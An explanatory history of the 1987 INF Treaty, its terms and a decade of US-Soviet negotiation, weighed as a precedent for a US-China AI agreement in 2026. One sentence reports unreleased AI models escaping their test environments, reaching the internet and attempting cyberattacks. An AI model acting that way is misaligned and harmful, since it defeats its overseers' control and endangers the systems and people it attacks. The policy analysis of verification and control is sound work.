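# The 1987 INF Treaty as a Precedent for an AI Agreement Between Rival States

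## The missiles, the treaty and its use in arguments about AI

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, after six years of interrupted negotiation. It entered into force on 1 June 1988, and within three years the two countries had scrapped 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew because it judged that a Russian cruise missile breached the ban.

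In 2026 the treaty came up in the debate over whether the United States and China could agree to restrain AI. Shortly before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in May, US senator Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and asked the same of Trump and Xi. In September Sanders (2026) called for a comprehensive treaty to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. He again cited a nuclear agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev reached in the 1980s, without naming it, and only the INF Treaty fits that description.

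Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), he describes the INF Treaty as a lopsided bargain that Moscow accepted because it could no longer afford the arms race. He thinks a US-Chinese agreement on AI development is very unlikely for now.

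### The missiles on each side

The dispute began with the SS-20, a ballistic missile that the Soviet Union started to deploy in the mid-1970s. (A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts to its target along an arc.) It replaced two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5, which were inaccurate, carried one warhead each and mostly stayed in one place. They also ran on liquid fuel and took a long time to ready, which gave American reconnaissance some chance of noticing the preparations. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains that the SS-20 had none of these weaknesses. It carried three warheads, used solid fuel and travelled on a vehicle that its crew could keep hidden until they raised the missile to fire. It had a range of about 5,000 kilometres, so it could hit most Western European capitals from deep inside the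 Soviet Union. It could also reach China, Japan and South Korea, but not the continental United States.

The United States responded with two weapons. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile with one warhead and a range of about 1,800 kilometres by the US figure. The other was a ground-launched cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless aircraft, which the US Air Force adapted from the Navy's Tomahawk and put on a mobile launcher. It was much slower than a ballistic missile, but it was very accurate, had a longer range than the Pershing II, and flew on a course that defenders would find hard to observe or intercept. NATO, the Western military alliance, planned to station 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles across five European countries.

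Both American weapons could reach Soviet territory from those bases, while Soviet missiles of this class threatened America's allies rather than the United States.

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, by the historians Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, puts the Pershing II's flight time to its Soviet targets at under 15 minutes. It also records a dispute over the figure, with Soviet officials and Western peace movements saying five to eight minutes and NATO's military experts saying 15 to 20. Much of the difference depended on when one started counting. Soviet-bloc reconnaissance could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes, so even NATO's figure left Moscow five to ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real and how to respond. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs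 that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head".

Western Europe faced a similar problem. The SS-20 was mobile and solid-fuelled, so there was little sign when one was being prepared for launch. Shorter-range Soviet missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia were even closer, and threatened NATO's missile bases. When missiles can arrive within minutes and might be destroyed just as quickly, both governments are under pressure to fire early. The National Security Archive (2019), a research centre that publishes declassified documents, cites the judgement that missiles with such short flight times were the most likely to turn a local clash into general nuclear war.

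### The terms

*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) bans intermediate-range missiles, which fly more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres, and shorter-range missiles, which fly from 500 to 1,000. Each party had to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles within three years and its shorter-range missiles within 18 months, together with their launchers, and "not have such systems thereafter". Neither party could produce or flight-test any missile of either class from the day the treaty took effect.

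The ban covered missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had argued for keeping some non-nuclear missiles, but Reagan overruled him. The ban also applied worldwide. According to Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviet Union kept about a third of its missiles of the banned types east of the Ural mountains, including 162 SS-20s to threaten China. Mobile missiles deployed against China could be moved within weeks to threaten Germany.

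The treaty had no expiry date. A party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to describe those events and give six months' notice.

Much of the treaty's text defines which missiles are banned. The negotiators listed existing types by name. For a new ballistic missile, the range is the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it, and for a new cruise missile, it is the distance the missile can fly before its fuel runs out. If one missile of a type falls within the banned range, the treaty treats every missile of that type as falling within it. Listing missiles by name mattered because even a missile's range could be disputed. Soviet negotiators maintained that the SS-23, one of their newest missiles, flew only 400 kilometres, but they still gave it up.

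Gassert and colleagues break down the missiles that the two countries had eliminated by May 1991 as follows.

| Class | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (over 1,000 and up to 5,500 km) | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 (a cruise missile tested but never deployed): 889 | 234 Pershing II, 443 ground-launched cruise missiles: 677 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23: 957 | 169 Pershing IA: 169 |
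| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Of that difference, 788 were shorter-range missiles, a class in which the Americans had only an ageing type in storage. The two totals for intermediate-range missiles look fairly close, but they understate the gap in warheads, since each SS-20 carried three and each American missile carried one.

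### What stayed outside

The treaty applied to missiles launched from the ground. It did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, where the United States held a large advantage, as McGuire stresses in his Council on Foreign Relations article. It also did not cover intercontinental missiles, which have ranges above 5,500 kilometres. British and French nuclear forces were excluded because neither country was a party. The treaty also exempted a few ground-launched devices, including interceptors built solely to shoot down objects in flight and a limited number of research rockets.

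The treaty also did not require anyone to destroy a nuclear warhead. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, an annex with the same force as the treaty, allowed the owner to remove the "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" before a missile reached the place of destruction. Crews then burned or blew up the stages of a Pershing II and cut the body of a cruise missile in half lengthwise. They cut launchers apart away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. The owner kept the warhead. Gassert and colleagues cite a 1990 report that the Pershing II's warhead was about to return to Europe inside a new aircraft bomb.

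Bohlen and colleagues estimate that the destroyed missiles made up only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals. Critics loudly objected at the time that the share was small, which was true, but they missed what the two governments wanted from the treaty. Each gave up a particularly fast and provocative way of delivering warheads while keeping ample means of destroying the other. Bohlen and colleagues call the remaining long-range forces "strategic insurance" and think that this insurance left both sides freer to bargain over the rest. The treaty is therefore not an example of rivals renouncing a decisive weapon.

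### Some terms from arms control

Earlier nuclear agreements between the superpowers set ceilings on how far an arsenal could grow, while the INF Treaty eliminated a class of weapons. A violation of a ban is easier to prove, because finding one missile is enough. Under a ceiling of 100 missiles, an observer who spots one still has to find and count the others. Elimination also lets two sides with unequal arsenals end up equal. Richter describes this principle as reciprocity of results, which does not require the two sides' reductions to match at each step.

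Verification is how each party checks whether the other is keeping the agreement. States had long relied on national technical means, chiefly their own satellites, and the INF Treaty added on-site inspection, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under agreed rules. No method removes all doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political decision, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear test bans.

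Verification guards against breakout, which means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Breakout with missiles takes time because a government that wants a new force has to build it and will usually want to test it. The treaty banned both, so a government that cheated risked discovery well before it had anything useful. Daley doubts that AI would allow as much time. He writes that if monitors detect a forbidden model only after its developers have trained and copied it, they learn of the violation too late to have had any warning.

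Parity means rough equality between rivals in the forces or capabilities that matter to the bargain. Whether it exists depends on which forces one counts. In 1987 the superpowers were near parity in long-range nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union was well ahead in ground-launched intermediate and shorter-range missiles and well behind in sea- and air-launched ones.

### What an AI agreement could restrict

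Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer runs an immense number of arithmetic operations over large amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The computation used to train or run a model is called compute. Many proposals for AI agreements start with chips, buildings and power supplies because these are physical things that outsiders can look for.

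*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines arms control to include agreements on any stage of a weapon's life, from research and development to production, fielding and use. Applied to AI, this definition covers three rather different kinds of agreement, and people who call for "an AI treaty" do not always say which they want.

The most modest kind of agreement restricts how AI is used but leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay in China Focus, takes this accord as its starting point. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed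 to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

A second kind would restrict capabilities by banning models with certain dangerous abilities, or banning their release. These abilities might include carrying out large-scale cyberattacks, helping to make biological weapons or acting beyond human control. The "AI redlines" that Sanders wants scientists to draw up suggest this approach. However, capabilities are hard to measure. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recalls that naval treaties limited warships by tonnage but finds no equivalent unit for AI, since the number of parameters in a model (the internal values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do.

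The most demanding kind would restrict the training of more powerful models. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a bill in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end. An agreement between states would probably need a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the parties must declare a run, submit it to monitoring or refrain from it. Daley describes a mild version in which the United States and China declare large runs in advance and let monitors watch them, but may still carry them out. He acknowledges that compute is a stand-in for capability. Better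 algorithms can get more out of the same computation, and a model can gain new abilities from extra computation at the time of use, without a new training run.

The INF Treaty does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its rules on use served the larger aim of eliminating the missiles. It forbade launching shorter-range missiles and let each side launch up to 100 intermediate-range ones in the first six months as a way of destroying them. The treaty defined the banned weapons by a capability, range, and prohibited owning, making or flight-testing them, but not designing them. That worked because range is a physical property that can be observed in a test flight, and because the parties could list a particular missile by name if they disagreed about it. Frontier models have no such convenient property so far, and a ban on more powerful ones would apply to systems that do not yet exist,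 whereas the missiles of 1987 were already on launchers or in storage.

Under the INF Treaty, two hostile governments gave up weapons they had spent a decade building and let each other's inspectors in to watch. But the treaty covered particular weapons, came at a particular moment in their rivalry, and left both sides with other arsenals to fall back on. Whether it is a good precedent for an AI agreement remains an open question, and the answer depends on which of those conditions would have to recur.

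## How the treaty was negotiated, 1977 to 1987

The treaty's central term, that neither country would keep any intermediate-range missiles, began as an American proposal in November 1981. Soviet leaders refused it for more than five years, and some of the American officials who backed it had expected them to refuse. Before signing the treaty, the two governments exchanged many offers, rejected most of them, and at one point stopped meeting for more than fifteen months.

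The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff paper written for the Senate, records the offers in detail. It argues the American case throughout and treats many Soviet proposals as tactics, so its numbers are more useful than its judgements about motives.

### Alarm in Bonn and the dual-track decision

Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned about the SS-20 in a speech in London in October 1977. The superpowers were then finishing SALT II, a treaty that would fix rough parity in their long-range nuclear forces. Schmidt argued that this parity made the Soviet lead in Europe more dangerous. If neither superpower could gain from a long-range exchange, an American president might not risk one to defend West Germany. NATO officials called this worry "decoupling", the separation of America's nuclear forces from Europe's defence, and it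 came back at every later stage of the negotiation.

President Jimmy Carter's officials were less worried. They thought American long-range weapons already offset the SS-20, and the United States had nothing similar in development. Bohlen and colleagues write that Washington agreed to respond, mainly to calm its allies. Engineers had to increase the planned range of the new Pershing missile from about 800 kilometres to 1,800 so that it could reach far into the Soviet Union. The West German government refused to be the only host of the new missiles, which is one reason the plan included cruise missiles for four other countries.

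NATO ministers adopted the plan in Brussels on 12 December 1979. Under this dual-track decision, the United States would prepare to deploy 572 single-warhead missiles in Europe from late 1983 and would meanwhile offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. The allies also required that the talks cover only American and Soviet weapons and that any limits be equal, worldwide and verifiable. American negotiators held to these conditions throughout the talks.

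Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The invasion worsened relations for several years and halted treaty negotiations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials held some discussions in 1980, but formal talks did not open until 30 November 1981, in Geneva, when Ronald Reagan was president.

### The zero option

The idea of going to zero came from Bonn. Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, faced a mass peace movement that reached well into their own parties, and they wanted a negotiating aim that the movement's supporters could accept. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes how they lobbied Washington for the zero proposal through 1981.

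The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, championed the zero option in Washington, for quite different reasons. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter from a biography of the US negotiator Paul Nitze, quotes what he told Reagan's National Security Council on 13 October 1981. "The Soviets will certainly reject an American 'zero option' proposal," he said, but whether they did or not, the United States would come out as "the White Hats". The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, thought it a mistake to open with a position that could not lead to a negotiation, and wanted to propose "the lowest possible number" instead. When Haig conceded that zero was the ultimate goal, Weinberger replied that they should say so, and Reagan agreed.

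On 18 November 1981, Reagan announced that the United States would cancel its Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s.

People had reason to think Reagan meant the zero option to fail. The Soviet missiles were already in service, while the American ones would not arrive for two years, or might never arrive if the protesters succeeded. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares the offer to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds". Many West German peace activists opposed the zero option because they expected it to deadlock the talks, and arms control supporters in the State Department had the same worry. Geiger writes that Weinberger and his assistant secretary Richard Perle favoured it because they expected a deadlock.

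Reagan's own motives are harder to judge. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, argues that he was sincere. Reagan detested nuclear weapons, and one of his complaints about SALT II was that it limited the future growth of arsenals when he wanted cuts. Weinberger's remark shows that a leading sponsor of the zero option expected the Soviets to refuse it, but not that Reagan wanted them to. Reagan kept returning to the zero option long after it had served its purpose as publicity.

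The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, responded by proposing a freeze on deployments in Europe, where the United States did not yet have any of the new missiles. His negotiators in Geneva then proposed that each side cut its "medium-range" missiles and aircraft in Europe to 600 by 1985 and to 300 by 1990. They counted British and French weapons on the Western side, along with American aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs. Under that count, NATO could not have deployed any Pershing II missiles, and the United States would have had to withdraw aircraft it needed mainly for conventional war. The United States rejected the proposal.

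### The walk in the woods

Nitze had negotiated with Soviet officials before, and he did not expect them to accept the zero option. He also feared that the protests in Europe would weaken allied resolve before the missiles were due to be deployed. In mid-July 1982 he arranged to meet his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, outside Geneva. On a walk together, they went through four papers that Nitze had written without clearing them with the White House or the State Department.

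Their package would have allowed each side 75 missile launchers in Europe. An American launcher carried four cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have had 300 warheads there and the Soviet Union 225. In exchange, the United States would have given up the Pershing II, the fast missile that most worried Moscow, and kept only the slower cruise missiles. The Soviet Union could have kept up to 90 SS-20s in Asia.

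Neither government wanted the formula. Weinberger's office objected that the Soviet Union would keep ballistic missiles in the region while the United States gave up its own. Richard Boverie, a National Security Council official, warned that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions and might have undercut the zero option by discussing anything else. Bohlen and colleagues give more weight to the lack of support in Moscow. The formula never reached the formal talks, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in January 1983. Shortly before that, the White House had dismissed Nitze's immediate superior, though Nitze kept his post.

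### British and French missiles, and the walkout

Two months later, in March 1983, Reagan stopped insisting on zero as a first step and offered an interim agreement that would allow each side an equal number of warheads worldwide, at any level below the 572 that NATO had planned. Soviet negotiators would not name a figure, so the Americans suggested several between 50 and 450. Helmut Kohl, who had replaced Schmidt as chancellor the previous autumn, had pressed for an offer of this kind. With deployment approaching, he and other European leaders needed to show voters that Washington was willing to compromise.

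The Soviet side rejected every proposed number because it opposed any American missiles. Its stated reason was that Britain and France already had 162 missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators regarded these as NATO missiles ultimately under American control, and wanted enough SS-20s to match them. The Americans replied that Britain and France controlled their own forces and were not parties to the talks.

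By the autumn both sides were proposing a limit of 420 warheads, but on different terms. In October Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to reduce to about 140 SS-20s in Europe with 420 warheads, roughly his count of the British and French total. The United States would have had no missiles of its own there. On 15 November the Americans proposed 420 warheads for each superpower worldwide, which would have required the Soviets to make cuts in Asia as well and accept American missiles in Europe. Under a last Soviet idea, "equal reductions", Moscow would have removed 572 warheads if NATO cancelled all 572 of its own. This would again have left the United States with no such missiles in Europe, while the Soviet force would still have been large.

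On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament confirmed the deployment after a heated debate, and the first Pershing IIs arrived within hours. The Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations the next day, though it had stayed when cruise missiles reached Britain slightly earlier. Moscow also broke off the talks on long-range weapons, moved shorter-range SS-12s into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent missile submarines closer to the American coast.

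Both sides kept building during the talks. According to Nitze, the Soviet Union had 140 SS-20s in place when NATO made its decision in 1979 and 360 when the talks collapsed. The Soviets began work on more than ten new SS-20 bases the following year. The United States had 102 missiles operational in Europe by the end of 1984.

### Back to Geneva

In January 1985 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to restart negotiations with three parallel sets of talks, on long-range weapons, intermediate-range weapons, and defence and space. The third set was included because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme Reagan had announced in March 1983 to find a way to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet negotiators wanted to restrain SDI, and they could do so by withholding agreement on missiles until the Americans made concessions on defences.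 The new American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, made it a main aim to separate the two issues.

The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The first Soviet proposal, a freeze on both sides' deployments in Europe, would have preserved a Soviet advantage in warheads of more than eight to one, by the American count. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes the main later offers as follows.

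| Date and source | In Europe | In Asia | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1985, Soviet | 100 to 120 US cruise missiles for a limited time and no Pershing IIs; Soviet warheads to equal the American, British and French total | Freeze on SS-20s, if US forces in the region did not change | Refused: no equality between the superpowers |
| November 1985, US | 140 launchers each, with 420 to 450 warheads | Soviet cuts in the same proportion, giving equal worldwide totals | Moscow put forward a different plan in January |
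| January 1986, Soviet | No missiles on either side after five to eight years, if Britain and France did not build up their forces | No cuts in the first stage | Refused: conditions on allies, nothing on Asia or shorter-range missiles |
| February 1986, US | 140 launchers each by the end of 1987, half that a year later, none by the end of 1989 | Proportional cuts, reaching zero at the same time | Refused as the old zero option |
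| September 1986, Soviet | 100 warheads each, but no Pershing IIs | A limit at an unstated level, without cuts | Refused: no cuts in Asia, and Washington wanted to keep some Pershing IIs |
| September 1986, US | 100 warheads each, including Pershing IIs | 100 Soviet warheads at most, with an equal number allowed on US territory | Still open when the leaders met in October |

The January 1986 proposal, part of Gorbachev's plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, was the first Soviet offer that did not reserve some SS-20s in Europe to balance the British and French. It still required those two countries to freeze their arsenals, but the Soviets dropped that demand over the summer. Glitman recalled in an oral history for ADST, the American diplomats' oral-history association, that a Soviet general asked him in Moscow that August, without any lead-up, whether he would accept 100 missiles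 left in Europe. Glitman said yes, and the general confirmed, when asked, that British and French weapons would be neither counted nor affected. By then the two sides had also stopped discussing aircraft, which the Soviets had wanted to include since 1981.

### Reykjavik and the link to missile defence

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Glitman had prepared for an agreement to limit each side to 100 warheads in Europe. The leaders went further and agreed in principle to allow none in Europe and 100 each elsewhere, which meant about 33 SS-20s in Soviet Asia and 100 single-warhead missiles on American territory. The Soviet side also accepted the principle of on-site inspection and offered to freeze its shorter-range missiles.

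The leaders did not conclude an agreement because Gorbachev made the whole package conditional on confining SDI research to laboratories. Reagan would not accept limits that his officials believed would cripple the programme, so the missile deal failed with the rest of the package. The American overview calls the demand unjustifiable and points out that Soviet negotiators had earlier agreed that a missile treaty could be concluded separately.

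They had changed their minds several times. According to Glitman, Moscow linked the two issues when the talks resumed in 1985, separated them during Gorbachev's visit to Paris that October, linked them again in January 1986, separated them in February, and linked them once more at Reykjavik. For months afterwards, Soviet diplomats insisted on the whole package and avoided discussing missiles in detail.

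On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated the missiles in Europe from the other issues for the last time. He proposed taking them "out of the block of issues" and signing a treaty on them alone. Four days later the Americans presented a draft based on the Reykjavik numbers. The two sides began their first real attempts at a joint text that spring.

### Double zero

Gorbachev's February offer left out the shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres). The Soviet Union had about 135 deployed and the United States had none. From East Germany or Czechoslovakia they could hit many of the same targets as an SS-20, and the Americans had insisted since 1981 that a treaty must restrict them too.

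Shultz raised the problem with Gorbachev in Moscow on 14 April 1987. In Glitman's account, Gorbachev made three offers in that conversation. He first offered to withdraw the missiles from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and then freeze numbers, but Shultz said that a freeze would not be equal. Gorbachev then suggested that each side keep none in Europe and 100 elsewhere, following the Reykjavik pattern. Shultz objected that such missiles were easy to move back. Finally, Gorbachev offered to eliminate them everywhere, the second zero of what became known as "double zero". This met the American demand for equality, but Shultz said he would have to consult the allies before answering.

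On the flight to Brussels, Glitman wrote the argument that Shultz would make to the NATO allies. NATO could accept zero shorter-range missiles on both sides, or it could deploy its own to match the Soviet ones. Glitman argued that if NATO did neither, it would be choosing to stay behind the Soviets, and no government could defend that choice to its voters.

The offer almost split the West German government. Genscher and his Liberals wanted to accept at once, since the Soviet Union would have to scrap far more missiles than NATO. Kohl's Christian Democrats were alarmed because, with both classes gone, the ground-launched nuclear missiles left in central Europe would have ranges under 500 kilometres, and most of their targets would be in East or West Germany. The party's slogan became "The shorter the nukes' range, the deadlier for the Germans". The defence minister, Manfred Wörner, wrote to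 Kohl that a double zero could weaken America's commitment to Europe, and that the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional armies would count for more. Bernard Rogers, the American general who commanded NATO's forces, criticised the idea in public.

These were serious objections. Only the previous October, NATO ministers had approved guidelines under which NATO's first nuclear strike would be aimed directly at Soviet territory, as a signal to stop the war. West Germany had wanted this policy for decades, and the treaty would remove some of the weapons best suited to carrying it out.

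Matching the Soviet missiles was not attractive either. The most likely way to do it was to remove the Pershing II's second stage, which would turn it into a shorter-range weapon, the Pershing IB. But that would have left the missile the protesters hated most on German soil. It would also have suggested that technicians could lengthen a Pershing's range as easily as they shortened it, after the West German government had spent years assuring people that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow.

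Kohl looked for support and found little. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, disliked the second zero, but she faced an election in June and her government accepted it. She then called for a "firebreak" against further cuts, with modernised weapons below 500 kilometres, which was what German conservatives feared. President François Mitterrand told Kohl that France would not block the second zero. On 15 May Kohl's office proposed that the talks cover every range from zero to 1,000 kilometres, without consulting Genscher's ministry or the allies. Newspaper reports the next day differed on whether he supported the zero option. On 17 May his party lost its majority in a state election.

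The coalition accepted double zero on 1 June. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed it on 12 June, in wording that Geiger finds almost identical to the West German compromise. The Americans presented it in Geneva on 16 June.

### From Europe to the world

Each side was still allowed the 100 warheads that the leaders had agreed on at Reykjavik. Japanese officials complained that Europe would be safe while they remained under threat. The Americans had always preferred a worldwide ban, partly because it would be much easier to verify. Glitman pressed his Soviet counterpart on why Gorbachev, who was courting Asian governments, would keep missiles pointed at them when he was willing to remove the ones in Europe.

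Over lunch in Geneva on 17 June, General Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry offered to take back to Moscow a proposal that the Soviet Union accept a worldwide ban on both classes of missile if the United States agreed to destroy its missiles and launchers. The United States had wanted to keep the right to convert some of them, for example by turning Pershing IIs into Pershing IBs. Glitman received permission to reply unofficially that the United States would consider giving up that right.

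Gorbachev accepted the worldwide ban on 22 July 1987, in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper, *Merdeka*. The American proposal of 28 July ruled out converting existing missiles or transferring them to other countries. Moscow had given up far more over the years, but this was a real American concession, and it removed an option Washington had kept in case the allies rejected the second zero.

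### West Germany's Pershing IAs

One dispute remained that neither superpower could settle alone, over the West German air force's 72 Pershing IAs. These older missiles had a range of about 750 kilometres, and the United States held their nuclear warheads. Since late April Soviet negotiators had demanded that the treaty cover these weapons. The Americans refused to bargain over an ally's weapons, the same principle that had kept British and French forces out of the treaty.

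The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained in July that he could not find anyone to talk to about the missiles. The Americans told him that the missiles were German, and the Germans told him that the warheads were American and that Bonn was not part of the Geneva talks. He asked Genscher whether a worldwide ban would make it easier for West Germany to give the missiles up "voluntarily". Two weeks later, Gorbachev announced that he would accept such a ban. In August Kvitsinsky, Nitze's counterpart in the earlier talks and now the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, visited Genscher on holiday in France to warn him that the treaty was at risk.

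The missiles had little military value by then and would have reached the end of their service life in the early 1990s. On 26 August Kohl declared that West Germany would dismantle them if the superpowers carried out their treaty. His declaration surprised the Americans and so angered his Bavarian allies in the Christian Social Union that they withdrew their ministers from the cabinet for some weeks.

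His announcement allowed all sides to keep to their principles. The treaty would not apply to German missiles, but the Americans agreed separately that once West Germany had ended the arrangement by its own decision, they would remove the sections that carried the warheads and destroy them by the same procedures they used for their own.

### Signature and ratification

Shultz and Shevardnadze announced agreement in principle in September 1987. Their negotiators still had to settle how fast to destroy the missiles and most of the inspection details. The Soviets had asked for five years, with equal percentage cuts from the start, while the Americans wanted three years, with the larger Soviet force reduced first. In October the two sides agreed on the three-year and 18-month deadlines that the treaty sets.

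The delegations worked almost around the clock for two months and finished initialling the text on the American military aircraft taking them to Washington. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. Three days later, Shultz and ministers from the five European countries that hosted American missiles signed an agreement allowing Soviet inspectors onto the missile bases.

The treaty then needed the US Senate's consent. In January 1988, Senator Claiborne Pell asked the administration for an account of the negotiations, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency provided its overview in response. Glitman says verification became a major issue in the hearings, as the negotiators had expected.

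The other main objection, which Schmidt had raised in 1977, was that if American missiles left Europe, the Soviet Union might no longer believe that an attack there meant nuclear war with the United States. Conservative critics, including former president Richard Nixon and his secretary of state Henry Kissinger, made this objection in 1987, and some European allies shared their doubts. Shultz answered in April that year that America's long-range forces were enough to deter an attack. Kohl complained privately that Washington was now repeating the peace movement's old argument.

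The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988. The allies continued to quarrel until a NATO summit in May 1989, because Britain and the United States wanted new nuclear weapons with ranges below 500 kilometres and West Germany opposed them.

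## Two arguments for taking the treaty as a model

People who cite Cold War arms control in the AI debate give Washington opposite advice. Some want Trump and Xi to negotiate limits now, as Reagan and Gorbachev did. Others want the United States to pull further ahead first, because they think Moscow accepted unfavourable terms only when it was losing. Both groups tend to mention the INF Treaty only briefly, alongside other treaties, and the most detailed proposal for an AI agreement borrows very little from it.

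### Negotiate now

The argument for immediate talks has three premises: the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in the 1980s while they were still enemies; a catastrophe that would hit both sides gives each a reason to stop, whatever it thinks of the other; and verification can take the place of trust between rivals. Nobody prominent in the debate presents all three with the INF Treaty as evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders supplies the first two, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supply the third.

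Sanders's position hardened during 2026. In late April he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the "existential threat" of AI and how their countries could cooperate on it. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes this as a break with both parties, which treat AI as a race between the two countries. Before the Beijing summit in May, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and agree on which AI behaviour is dangerous, to ensure that models are safe and effective, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

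By September Sanders wanted the treaty itself. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower development of frontier AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) links those calls to several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Sanders replied that the executives' support for a slowdown was not enough, according to the Indian news site Jagran.

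Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported his appeal on 14 September. He repeated it on 20 September, four days before Xi visited Washington. Sanders wrote that a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence would be "the deal of the century". Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated to prevent a nuclear war, he argued, and Trump and Xi likewise had to negotiate to prevent AI "from acting independently of human control".

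Sanders bases the comparison on the size of the danger. In the 1980s, two hostile leaders reached an agreement because the alternative threatened both of them, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to AI. He does not discuss what either superpower gave up, how long the talks took or how each side checked on the other.

Martin and Kelly (2026) defend a similar conclusion in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, without relying on fear or goodwill. They use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

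### Kissinger and Allison's case

The best-known earlier argument for US-Chinese arms control on AI, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), is much more cautious than Sanders's. Henry Kissinger, who had criticised the INF Treaty in 1987, wrote it with Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. The article gives the INF Treaty one sentence in a list of Cold War agreements, between the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the treaties on long-range missiles.

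Kissinger and Allison start from the fact that in 2023 only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They thought this gave the two governments a short time to set guidelines for everyone, much as Washington and Moscow had done when they were the two nuclear superpowers.

They then argue that rivals can share interests while each is still trying to win. The superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. They informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other states and from terrorists, so each told the other how it secured its arsenal. All this began before either accepted that it could not escape the other's ability to destroy it. After both accepted that, they also limited the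 weapons themselves.

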